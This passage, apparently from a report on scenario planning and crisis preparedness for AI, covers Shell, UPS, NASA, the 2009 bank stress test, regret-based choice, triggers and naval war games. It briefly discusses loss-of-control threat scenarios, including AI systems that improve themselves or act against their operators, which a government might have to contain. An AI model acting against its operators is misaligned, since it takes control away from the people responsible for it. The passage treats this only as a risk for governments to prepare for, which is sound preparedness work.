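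*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces much of the legend of Shell's scenario planning to business journalists and publishers of the late 1980s and 1990s. Two articles by Shell insiders from 1979 and 1980 present scenarios as an ordinary planning aid and don't mention Wack. Fosbrook calls a direct link between scenarios and better strategy or financial success at Shell "questionable". The magazine *strategy+business*, by contrast, credits Wack's team and its successors with alerting Shell's directors in advance to the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union.

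That list is hard to reconcile with *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013). Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked at Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. They report that Shell came close to ending the practice at least three times and that its top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s. If the directors ignored a warning, it cannot have done much to help Shell respond in 1986.

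Turnbull replies to Fosbrook that Wack's papers show the scenarios did influence the company, but much of the influence Turnbull documents was on government policy. Shell hoped that if importing countries saved energy, producers would have less power over them and governments would have less reason to interfere in the oil business. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, goes further and treats the scenarios largely as a means of persuading managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had a future. On this view, the scenarios affected the argument over regulation more than Shell's readiness for an embargo.

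Comparing Shell with its competitors also weakens the case for its scenarios. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, BP had foreseen in 1967 that producers might restrict supply, and Turnbull found that BP also warned the British government. Oil companies in general made very large profits from the higher price after the embargo, so Shell's good results in those years are poor evidence that its planners helped.

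Shell's scenarios gave part of the company a ready explanation of what was happening in October 1973, which probably helped its managers accept sooner that the years of steady growth were over. Shell now describes its scenarios as one of many inputs to its strategy.

### The UPS purchase

Few other companies have left such a detailed record. The American parcel company UPS held a scenario exercise in 1997, and its managers later partly credited it for the 2001 purchase of Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of franchised shipping shops. UPS mostly served businesses, and the scenarios had drawn attention to its weak contact with consumers and small firms.

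The link between the scenarios and the decision is direct here, and the decision is documented. But the managers explained it in hindsight, and a parcel company might well have bought a chain of parcel shops without any scenarios. The purchase was also a chance to grow, which managers like to take, so it shows that scenarios can contribute to a large investment, but not that they can persuade a company to pay for protection against a shock.

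### Do companies that use scenarios perform better?

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared the results of many companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. Companies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital, according to *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the European Environment Agency's review of 52 works on scenarios. The reviewers found no other study that concretely measured the effect of scenarios on an organisation's performance.

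A correlation like this can arise even if scenario planning has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 are well run and earn a 12% return, and 50 are badly run and earn 6%, whether or not they use scenarios. If 40 of the well-run companies hold scenario workshops but only 10 of the badly run ones do, the companies that hold workshops earn an average return of 10.8%, and the others earn 7.2%.

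| | Well run (12% return) | Badly run (6% return) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use scenarios** | 40 | 10 | 10.8% |
| **Don't use scenarios** | 10 | 40 | 7.2% |

The scenario users earn 50% more than the others even though the workshops have no effect, which researchers call selection. Causation can also run the other way, because a company with high profits can afford a planning department. In the water industry, a regulator limits prices, so profits also depend heavily on its decisions. Britain has only a few dozen water companies, so a handful of unusual ones could change the result.

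Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) dealt with one of these problems by assessing large companies' foresight practices in 2008 and their performance in 2015. Companies whose foresight matched the needs of their business were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200% more. Profits in 2015 cannot have caused foresight in 2008, but profitable companies tend to stay profitable, so earlier profits could have paid for the foresight and also predicted the later results.

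Survivorship is a bigger problem over seven years, because a bankrupt company has no profits to report. Suppose ten equally valuable companies each make a bold bet after a scenario exercise. If five double in value and five fail, a study of the survivors would find growth of 100%, although the ten together are worth the same as before. Rohrbeck and Kum also measured foresight as a whole, which includes watching trends and new technologies, so their result doesn't show how much scenarios contributed.

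In an earlier survey of 77 large companies, Rohrbeck and Schwarz found that formal foresight helped the companies notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. Wilkinson and Kupers cite this survey as evidence that scenario planning works. Such surveys rely on companies' own reports, however, and people who run or pay for a foresight unit are unlikely to say that it has no effect.

Even a perfect study of profits would not settle whether scenario planning makes companies readier, because a backup system lowers profits every year until a shock comes. A more useful study would follow companies that took up scenario planning at different times and compare how quickly each responded to the same event.

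### When managers reject the scenarios

Organisations seldom publicise their failures, so the published ones are informative. In 2002, Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described a scenario exercise that failed at a large company they called Beta Co. Wright returned to the case in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008). Before the exercise, the researchers interviewed the nine senior managers. The company's strategy was clearly failing, and the managers knew it. One said that if nothing changed, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". The same manager said the decision belonged to the board.

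Wright and colleagues explain the failure with a theory of decision conflict that the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in the 1970s. In this theory, people who face a threat in effect work through four questions:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we don't change? | They carry on as before |
| Are the risks serious if we do change? | They switch without much thought |
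| Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? | They avoid the problem |
| Is there enough time to look for one? | They search in a panic |

Only people who answer "yes" or "maybe" to all four questions search carefully for a solution. Beta's managers got stuck on the third. They believed the old business was dying, but one described the team as "talented amateurs" in the fields it might enter. People in this position avoid the problem by postponing the decision, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of the current strategy, and the interviews contained examples of all three. According to the theory, scenarios make this worse, because a vivid account of the company failing increases managers' stress, and without an acceptable way out they avoid the problem even more.

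The same could happen at the invented bank. If the only remedy for "Open season" is a three-year replacement of the payment software, the directors might well decide that such attacks are far off. They would find it easier to take the scenario seriously if somebody had already proposed a backup system they could afford.

The interviews also fit simpler explanations. The managers may have passed the decision to the board because it was the board's to make. They may have hesitated because they had no good option and, as some admitted, knew little about what customers wanted. In that case, a workshop for the board or market research would have helped more than insight into the managers' stress. The exercise may also have been poor, and the researchers ran it themselves, so they are not neutral when they attribute its failure to their clients' psychology.

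Wright and colleagues compare Beta with a second company, where a scenario exercise succeeded, and argue that interviews beforehand can show whether managers are ready for such an exercise. But they made the comparison already knowing how both exercises had ended. Their theory would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the outcomes of twenty exercises before those exercises began.

The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center, the American government's base for human spaceflight, had the power to act on a set of scenarios but rejected them. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of the case by González and Heracleous, based on the experience of a researcher with more than three decades at NASA. In 2005, a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and the planning office chose a team from outside the leadership, which developed three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator"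 that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Most of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which started from the destinations NASA would fly to.

The integrator idea came back in the discussions that followed. The centre later formed alliances with industry, appointed a chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary. González and Heracleous conclude that scenarios can change an organisation slowly even after its leaders reject them. But NASA was also turning towards private companies, and signed its first agreements for commercial cargo flights in 2006. The centre would probably have moved in the same direction without the scenarios, though perhaps later or with less conviction. An effect that takes years also does little for readiness if the shock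 comes first.

### Scenarios by order of the regulator

Regulators could try to overcome companies' reluctance to use scenarios by making them compulsory. Wade and colleagues (2026) examined what 24 large Australian companies in six industries published about their climate scenarios. Many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most said little about how they had built the scenarios or how the results affected their strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investments, business models or risk management.

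The companies also used such different temperatures, data and assumptions that investors could hardly compare them, and a company could choose scenarios that made it look good. Some left the work to consultants, so their managers probably learned less from it.

Published reports are an imperfect guide to companies' decisions, because a company may keep its real plans confidential or claim changes it would have made anyway. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the rules required companies to disclose an analysis and they did. A regulator that wants AI scenarios to change behaviour would need to require something harder to fake, such as a record of the decision each scenario tested and the money or authority committed as a result. Bank stress tests go further, because a bad result can force a bank to hold more capital.

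### Why two reviews reach different verdicts

The European Environment Agency's reviewers found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about scenarios. Seventeen years later, Chermack and colleagues, who edited a special issue of *California Management Review* on scenario planning, wrote that the method has "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decisions.

The two reviews mostly applied different standards. Chermack and colleagues drew largely on research about what happens to participants. The agency's reviewers accepted that scenarios can help individuals learn and that the few studies of impact were generally favourable. But they wanted evidence that organisations do better as a result, and they had little more than the study by Phelps and colleagues. The later performance studies add to that evidence but don't solve the problem of selection.

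The reviews also had different purposes. The agency wanted to know whether scenarios would improve environmental policy, where several departments may share a problem and none is clearly the client. Chermack and colleagues were introducing a collection of articles on a method that several of them have spent their careers developing. To their credit, two of the four articles describe NASA's rejection and the Australian box-ticking, neither of which fits easily with the word "proven".

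The agency's review also contains a warning about sudden change, which the more favourable account mostly does not address. In 1999, an American commission examined 20 scenario studies of national security and found that they tended to extend current concerns into the future. In another comparison, of 22 scenario studies, none of those that relied on formal models included a surprise. The usual two-by-two grid may contribute to this, because teams tend to discard developments that do not seem to fit its two axes. The bank's grid includes a jump in AI hacking ability only because its directors were already worried about one.

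### Where decisions did change

Scenarios changed decisions when the people who heard them had the authority to make those decisions. Shell's managing directors could order a new planning system and start talks with governments, while Beta's managers were waiting for their board. NASA's leaders had the authority, but their decisions did not change, because the scenarios came from outsiders and contradicted what had made the leaders successful.

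The managers also needed an acceptable response. Shell could put off a refinery or buy a coal mine, and UPS could buy a chain of shops, but Beta's managers saw only bad options. An organisation preparing for a jump in AI capability should therefore work out acceptable responses before it presents the most frightening scenario.

Shell's planners had to connect the scenarios to each manager's own job. They did so in 1973, when they told refiners and producers different things, but apparently not in the 1980s. To remedy this, Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, began interviewing Shell's leaders about their concerns before writing any scenarios, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. His successor held more than 100 such interviews, each lasting three or four hours.

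Finally, in many cases most people acted on the scenarios only after events had proved them right. Wack admits that the embargo convinced the managers he had failed to persuade. Shell could tolerate this delay because refineries and tankers take years to build, so understanding the new situation a few months before its competitors was still an advantage. The invented bank would have only weeks, so its directors would be too late if they waited for the jump to convince them.

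## Turning scenarios into response capabilities and triggers

Directors who take a scenario seriously still have to decide what to pay for and when to use it. They can use robust decision making to choose between options when people cannot agree on probabilities. Capability-based planning helps them work out what the organisation must be able to do in a crisis, and triggers let them decide in advance when it will act.

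### Choosing by regret

The research institute RAND developed robust decision making for choices in which nobody knows how likely the possible futures are. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails, rather than forecasting the future and choosing the best plan for it. They then look for a more robust plan.

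Suppose the invented bank has three options. It can do nothing, keep a standing team that can patch software and reroute payments at short notice, or build a complete backup system. The bank tests each option against three futures, in which AI hacking ability grows slowly, follows the trend or jumps. The table gives the total loss in millions of dollars, including the cost of preparing, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same future:

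*regret = loss from this option − loss from the best option in that future*

| Option | Slow | Trend | Jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Standing team | 10 (10) | 10 (0) | 35 (5) | **10** |
| Full build | 30 (30) | 30 (20) | 30 (0) | 30 |

If a jump comes, the full build has the smallest loss, 30. A bank that did nothing would lose 100, so its regret, the extra loss compared with the best option, is 70. One common rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under that rule the bank would choose the standing team, although the team has the smallest loss only if AI progress follows the trend.

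The calculation so far uses no probabilities. Adding them shows how little the directors need to agree on. If slow growth and a jump were the only possible futures, and *p* were the probability of a jump, the expected losses would be:

- no preparation: 100*p*
- standing team: 10(1 − *p*) + 35*p* = 10 + 25*p*
- full build: 30

The team is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 10/75 (about 13%), and better than the full build if *p* is below 80%. A director who puts the chance of a jump at 20% can therefore vote for the same option as one who puts it at 70%.

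A well-known flaw of the regret rule is that its result can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose a broker offers the bank an insurance policy that costs 60 but, in a jump, pays out enough to cover the premium and every other loss. The best result in a jump is now 0, so the team's regret there rises from 5 to 35, while the largest regret of the full build stays at 30. Under the rule, the bank would now choose the full build, although the directors have learned nothing about the future and the policy has a largest regret of 70 (if AI progress follows the trend, the bank loses 80 with the policy, compared with 10 under the best option).

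The answer also depends on the guess that the team would limit the loss to 35 if a jump occurred. If the true figure were above 60, the full build would be the better choice even without the insurance policy. Before they vote, the directors should find out whether a small team could contain such an attack.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar comparison for firms and countries across four futures, in which accidents and misuse offset different shares of AI's benefits. Resilience mainly protects profit margins in the milder futures, but may determine whether a firm or even a state survives in the harsher ones. This is a good argument for investing in some resilience, but how much depends on what it costs in the milder futures.

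### A plan with a trigger in it

RAND applied the method to a real plan in 2007. Two years earlier, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, had adopted a long-range plan that did not consider climate change. It relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. RAND modelled the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry it out. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate.

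Costs rose that far only when rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, the share soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency therefore knew to watch these three conditions.

RAND then tested a version that kept the same first steps and added a trigger. Every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had passed a preset threshold. The trigger alone cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. Adding early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose that version.

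These are counts of model runs, so 120 out of 200 doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure. The model also assumes that the agency will act when the gap grows, which organisations often fail to do. And a water shortage builds up over years, while AI capability can jump suddenly, so checking AI signposts every five years would be of little use to a bank.

The method can also show which assumption a decision depends on. In 2007, the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed it, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the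 debate, though they are describing RAND's own work. Plans for AI often contain a similar assumption about what other people will do, for example that developers will keep their most dangerous models from the public.

### From scenarios to response capabilities

Robust decision making requires a list of options, and a government facing many kinds of emergency may not know what to put on it. In capability-based planning, officials describe a varied set of emergencies, list the tasks each would require, and group those tasks into response capabilities. One capability, such as search and rescue, can then serve in many emergencies.

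GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a review by the audit office of Congress, describes how the US Department of Homeland Security used this method after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The department began with 15 National Planning Scenarios and derived more than 1,600 tasks from them. Working with state and local officials, it picked out about 300 critical tasks and grouped these into 36 response capabilities, the Target Capabilities List. For example, the pandemic influenza scenario included the task of immunising people, which led to a capability called "mass prophylaxis", or giving preventive treatment to everyone affected in time to save lives.

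Twelve of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and the influenza pandemic. The president's Homeland Security Council, which developed the scenarios, left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, and other events it thought responders already knew how to handle. Some state and local officials and outside experts objected to the mix. The department replied that the scenarios only had to cover the full range of response needs, so it had no reason to rank them by risk.

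Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the mix of scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism. GAO's analysis suggests that the skew had a limited effect, because 30 of the 36 response capabilities were also useful in natural and accidental disasters. For example, rescuers need much the same skills whether a bomb or an earthquake has brought down a building. The bias was strongest in prevention, where every response capability concerned terrorism.

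The department also gave state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism, and local officials complained that the grants were too narrow. The law already required a special emphasis on terrorism, so the scenarios probably reflected the government's priorities more than they shaped them. GAO added that it was hard to tell what the grants had achieved, because there were no comparable standards for first responders' performance. The department therefore had no good way to check whether the country had the capabilities on its list.

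Scenarios also go out of date. The department issued a second version of the list, with 37 entries, in 2007. *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* shows how officials later matched each entry to a new set. Mengesha and colleagues say the scenarios from the mid-2000s were still shaping the list long after the threats had changed. AI scenarios could be out of date within a year.

The British government starts from risks instead. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), departments judge how likely each serious risk is over the next two to five years and how much harm it would do. They also write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. The pandemic scenario described influenza until Covid-19 arrived, and the government has since widened it to cover all five routes a disease can spread by.

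A separate exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, examines what the government could do. Mengesha and colleagues report that the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and that for the first time a "red team" tried to find weaknesses in it. They see it as the only existing British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, because the official risk register treats AI as a slow-moving, "chronic" risk. They think the assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios to test against.

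### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that tried to fill this gap. They chose four classes of threat and gave each class three axes with two values each, which makes eight combinations per class. They then looked for published scenarios to fit the combinations.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many have access | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not repeatedly improved itself |
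| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Actor has or lacks authority | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Actor has or lacks authority | Few or many have access |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access | AI acts alone or a human approves |

The axes are meant to stop one kind of scenario from dominating, as terrorism did in the American set, but they don't remove all bias. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the most severe one, so the collection leans towards catastrophe. It contains 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

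The team also listed 65 response capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make up the ability to cut off an AI system that is already in use. For each response capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3:

| Symbol | What the rater judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
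| A | Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| D | Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| N | Necessary: would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| E | Effectiveness | 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
| X | Externalities, or the harm done by the action itself | 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (severe or lasting harm to others) |

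A government can then apply whatever rule suits its goals. The paper's "no-regret" rule gives each response capability this score, where *s* stands for a scenario:

*score = |{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|*

The score is the number of scenarios in which a response capability is needed, helps at least partly and does no severe harm. If cutting off an AI service would help in ten scenarios but do severe harm in four of them, it scores six. An alternative rule, for a government that wants insurance against catastrophe, counts only the scenarios of global catastrophe or worse in which the response capability helps and has no substitute.

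"No-regret" has a different meaning here than in the bank's table. A response capability whose only downside is financial cost gets the best possible score for externalities, so it could be ruinously expensive and still pass. In the bank's table, the standing team has a regret of 10 if AI progress is slow, because the bank has to pay for it.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so coordination seems to help in almost every scenario. The main exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI systems met it in 32%, the highest share.

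All but one of the 13 would generally need preparation before the crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62%) and narrowest for cyberattacks (36%). This is plausible, since governments already have agencies that deal with cyberattacks but have never had to contain an AI system acting against its operators.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 response capabilities to be indispensable. A government that had only 11 of them might be no better off than one that had none. Even with all 12, if each independently had a 90% chance of working, they would all work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If this finding is right, it is a strong argument against preparing a little at a time. But it rests on the opinions of one or two people about crises that have never happened, and raters who picture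 a catastrophe may easily decide that every capability is essential.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge such limits and treat the specific ranking as tentative. A full grid would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations, each needing several judgements from several experts. Different choices of threat classes and axes would produce different scenarios. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids forecasting, but it makes the result depend on which scenarios are included. They also compared their scenarios with the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* and found, in a first pass, that each fits at least two of its five worlds.

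The method's largest gap for readiness is that it doesn't specify triggers. It identifies which capabilities a government should have, but not when to invest in them or use them. The raters also had to assume a "good-faith" government that would know when to act and agree to do so. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but they leave out detection and decision, the first two parts of any response.

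### The 2009 bank stress test

Nobody has to act on the pilot's results. In 2009, American regulators ran a scenario exercise with a binding result.

That February, with the financial crisis still deepening, the Federal Reserve and other regulators began to test whether the 19 largest US bank holding companies could survive a worse recession than forecasters expected. These companies held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) describes the procedure. The regulators wrote a baseline scenario that followed the consensus forecast and a "more adverse" one with higher unemployment, weaker output and a steeper fall in house prices. They estimated each bank's losses and revenue in the adverse scenario to the end of 2010, then checked how much capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, would remain.

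To pass, a bank had to end the adverse scenario with common capital (mostly ordinary shares) worth at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and at least 6% on a broader measure of capital. For example, a hypothetical bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $4 billion of common capital. If it started with $5 billion, then earned $3 billion and lost $6 billion in the scenario, it would have $2 billion left and would need to raise another $2 billion.

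Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by $74.6 billion in total. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion of that. The regulators published every bank's result on 7 May and gave the ten a month to submit a plan and until 9 November to raise the money. The Treasury offered to supply capital to any bank that could not find private investors.

Nine of the ten banks met the deadline. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, received $3.8 billion from the Treasury in December. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common capital, including $39 billion from new shares and similar securities and $9 billion from selling businesses and other assets. Across all 19 banks, common capital rose from 5.3% to 8.3% of risk-weighted assets during the year.

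The banks would have raised some of this capital anyway. Morgan Stanley needed $1.8 billion but raised $7 billion, so the test was not its only reason, and a recovering economy made it easier to sell shares. Still, the banks had to raise a specified sum by a specified date, and they did. This links a scenario to a response capability much more directly than anything in the records of Shell or UPS.

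The adverse scenario didn't have to be accurate, because its assumptions were strict enough overall to leave the banks with a wide margin. Critics said it was too mild, and unemployment did reach 10.0% at the end of 2009, slightly above the 9.7% it assumed. But house prices had fallen by only 2.4% in a year, compared with almost 21% in the scenario. The regulators also assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, more than in the worst years of the Great Depression.

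Copying the test for AI would be difficult because response capabilities are more specialised than capital and have no common unit. Capital absorbs losses whatever causes them, and regulators can measure it in dollars. A regulator could still use the same structure. For example, it might set a scenario of five days without payments, require every bank to show that it can restore them within one day, and limit the business of banks that can't. It would need to start early, because the 2009 exercise took nine months from the first announcement to the deadline.

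### When a trigger should go off

A trigger can react to a false alarm or miss a real jump, and the right balance depends on the cost of acting. Suppose the bank's directors put the chance of a jump next year at 5%. That is below 13%, so in the simple case with two futures they would do nothing. They then find a signpost that appears before 80% of jumps but also in 10% of the years without one. If it appears, the chance of a jump becomes:

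*(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.30*

At 30%, the standing team is worth having but the full build, which requires 80%, is not. A fairly unreliable signpost can therefore be good enough to trigger a cheap measure. The bank should set several triggers, so that inexpensive and reversible steps come first.

A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. In the earlier example, the unprepared bank needed 75 days to respond, while criminals needed 40 to attack. A trigger agreed in advance might remove the 10 days the bank spent deciding. The bank would still need 65 days, so the signpost would have to appear at least 25 days before criminals got hold of the new model. Earlier signposts are usually less reliable, which is another reason to attach cheap measures to them.

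### Disputed measurements and missing authority

A well-chosen trigger still fails if people can argue about whether it has been met. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, depending on the test setup. An organisation that had promised to act at 80% could have defended either acting or waiting, and waiting would have been easier. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can prevent joint action. They note that AI developers' published thresholds differ and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

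The bank regulators had such disputes too. During the stress test, a change in accounting rules made some of the banks' securities look less risky, and some staff wanted to apply it. The regulators used the new rule in the baseline scenario but kept the stricter treatment in the adverse one. They had agreed to settle such disputes by vote, although GAO found that they generally reached consensus. A trigger for AI also needs an agreed procedure, with a named tester, a fixed setup and a rule for what happens when results conflict. Since waiting is usually the more dangerous mistake in a fast crisis, it makes sense to start the cheap measures while the dispute continues.

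Someone must also have the power to act. Britain assigns each serious risk to a lead department, and the UK government (2025) says its internal plans for catastrophic risks set out the roles of the Cabinet Office and the lead department. But an AI crisis could involve several departments at once, and Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for working out which response capabilities the government as a whole would need. They recommend naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis in advance, which would cost little. New laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but a report can't lead to a response if nobody who receives it can act on it.

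For the invented bank, the difference between a good intention and a working trigger might look like this:

| | Good intention | Working trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | "AI models become dangerous" | A freely downloadable model builds working attacks from published security fixes |
| **Tester** | Nobody in particular | One named laboratory, with a second if the first is late |
| **Action** | "Review our security" | Install all security fixes within three days |
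| **Authority** | The board, at its next meeting | The head of security, immediately |
| **Money** | To be requested | Already in the budget |
| **Expiry** | None | The board renews or changes it every six months |

The authority row is the easiest to get wrong, because faster patching can interrupt customers' payments and the head of security may hesitate to use a power that has been written down but never used. The bank can test this by declaring the trigger crossed on a normal working day and timing how long the first fix takes to install.

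## War games and the decisions that followed them in defence

A drill like the one at the invented bank shows how fast people can carry out a plan, but not how well the plan works against somebody trying to defeat it. Armed forces use war games to test that. They also keep records, so historians can compare what the players learned with what their service later did and how the real war went.

War games have a mixed record of improving defence decisions. An American game in 1933 led to a better war plan years before the war. Other games produced accurate warnings that made no difference, and the organisers of one very expensive game steered it to the result they wanted.

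### The Newport games

Between 1919 and 1941, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, learned mainly by playing war games. In *The Blue Sword*, Vlahos (1980) counts 318 recorded games in the college's archives and reports that the class of 1932 spent 304 of 326 days on them. The naval historian Norman Friedman gives the games the most credit, arguing in *Winning a Future War* (2018) that they made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that won the Pacific war.

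Two teams of students, separated by a screen, commanded opposing fleets and drew their ships' movements on tracing paper. Umpires combined the tracks on a master chart and told the teams when their fleets met. The battle then moved to a tiled floor, where lead ships less than an inch long advanced in moves that each represented three minutes of battle. The players calculated gunfire damage by hand, in 45 steps. In the Hoover Institution's online discussion *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Jon Scott Logel of the college's war gaming department said that three minutes of battle could take 57 minutes to resolve in the 1930s.

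Japan was the enemy in 127 of the 136 strategic games that survive. The students spent the last month of each year on a single "Big Game". In most years they used it to test some or all of the navy's real plan for war with Japan, as Friedman explains in an essay for the Hoover Institution. The plan assumed that Japan would invade the Philippines, then an American possession. The US fleet would sail straight across the Pacific to relieve Manila and destroy the Japanese navy.

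The American fleet kept arriving in poor shape. Ten of its battleships were still afloat at the end of the 1928 game, and in 1933 only seven were undamaged after two massed torpedo attacks at night. Friedman says the Americans still won in 1933 because they had more ships, but the college's evaluator, Captain Van Auken, predicted that they would lose once the Japanese had gone home for repairs. Most of the American battleships were damaged below the waterline and had no dry dock within reach.

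Van Auken's staff also compared the routes, scouting and losses from several years of Big Games. His report went to the chief of naval operations, the navy's most senior officer, who replaced the dash to Manila with a slower advance from one island base to the next. The students were playing this version by 1935, and from 1943 the navy fought across the Pacific in much the same way.

The game's influence is hard to judge. American codebreakers had already learned that Japan knew about the old plan and had a good answer to it, yet the navy had kept the plan. Apparently, playing out a defeat themselves convinced its officers more than an intelligence report had. But an army officer remarked after the game that the army had long known the fleet would come too late. The game may mainly have given the navy a respectable reason to drop a plan that others already doubted.

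Friedman thinks this was the only time that a report on a game went to the chief of naval operations. Another Hoover Institution essay argues that the navy's leaders often dismissed the games, which had their effect mostly through the officers who played them. Soon after 1933, the navy moved the college into its education system and stopped asking the college for advice on new ships, for reasons Friedman could not find.

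### Ships, exercises and careers

Until then, the games had also influenced the navy in smaller ways. When the navy asked about its next aircraft carriers, the college's president replied with statistics from the 1930 games, and Friedman believes such answers shaped the ships. College staff also umpired the Fleet Problems, 21 large exercises at sea between 1923 and 1940.

War games and exercises at sea made up for each other's weaknesses. The rules of a game could only estimate how ships and crews would perform, while an exercise used real ones. But an exercise costs so much that everyone has to get a chance to take part. In one game at Newport, the player commanding the Japanese side spent weeks searching for an American fleet that had slipped away to the north. The players learned how large the Pacific is, but the same search in an exercise would have looked like an expensive failure.

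Chester Nimitz, Ernest King, William Halsey and Raymond Spruance, the admirals who led much of the Pacific war, had all studied at Newport, and the navy's War Plans Division accepted only graduates of the games. Both sides in the games had plenty of aircraft, so officers who had never flown learned what aircraft could do. Spruance, a cruiser specialist, later commanded carriers at the Battle of Midway in 1942. British officers at the equivalent college heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and Friedman considers their navy's record with carriers undistinguished. This contrast suggests that the games helped, but Britain's air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of those years, which could explain much of the difference.

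### What the players did not foresee

In 1960, Nimitz told the US Naval War College that nothing in the Pacific war had been a surprise except the kamikazes, Japan's suicide pilots. Sea History (2020) points out that he was playing to his audience.

He was certainly being generous. According to Friedman, the Americans who played the Japanese side fought as Americans would. They didn't know how good Japan's torpedoes were or how little effort its navy put into saving damaged ships. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming* (2026) lists Japan's skill at night fighting among the things the games largely missed. Night torpedo attacks were common in the games, and badly damaged the simulated American fleet in 1933, but the students underestimated how well Japan would carry them out.

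The largest error was the expectation that a single clash between lines of battleships would decide the war. The college taught this, and students fought that clash in 71 of the 106 tactical games, but it never took place.

The games did little for detection, the first part of readiness. Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, had said years earlier that America would "come into conflict with Japan", but the attack in December 1941 still surprised him. The new plan also meant the fleet could not relieve the Philippines in time. The army's chief of staff had accepted this by 1935, but army accounts of the fighting there in 1941 and 1942 are bitter that the fleet never came.

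### Warnings about Vietnam

Most of the Newport students would not hold high command for years, but the SIGMA games included people who were making policy at the time. The Pentagon began these games in 1962 to explore the growing war in Vietnam. According to a Hoover Institution panel, the players included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Joint Chiefs chairman Earle Wheeler and air force general Curtis LeMay.

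The archive record of the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a 1964 game in which three teams of about 15 people made two moves each, and umpires used their judgement instead of fixed rules to decide the results. War on the Rocks reports that a game director concluded that year that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam's own forces could deliver from the air or by commando raids. The Hoover panel says that the games also projected the failure of American bombing and a long, costly war.

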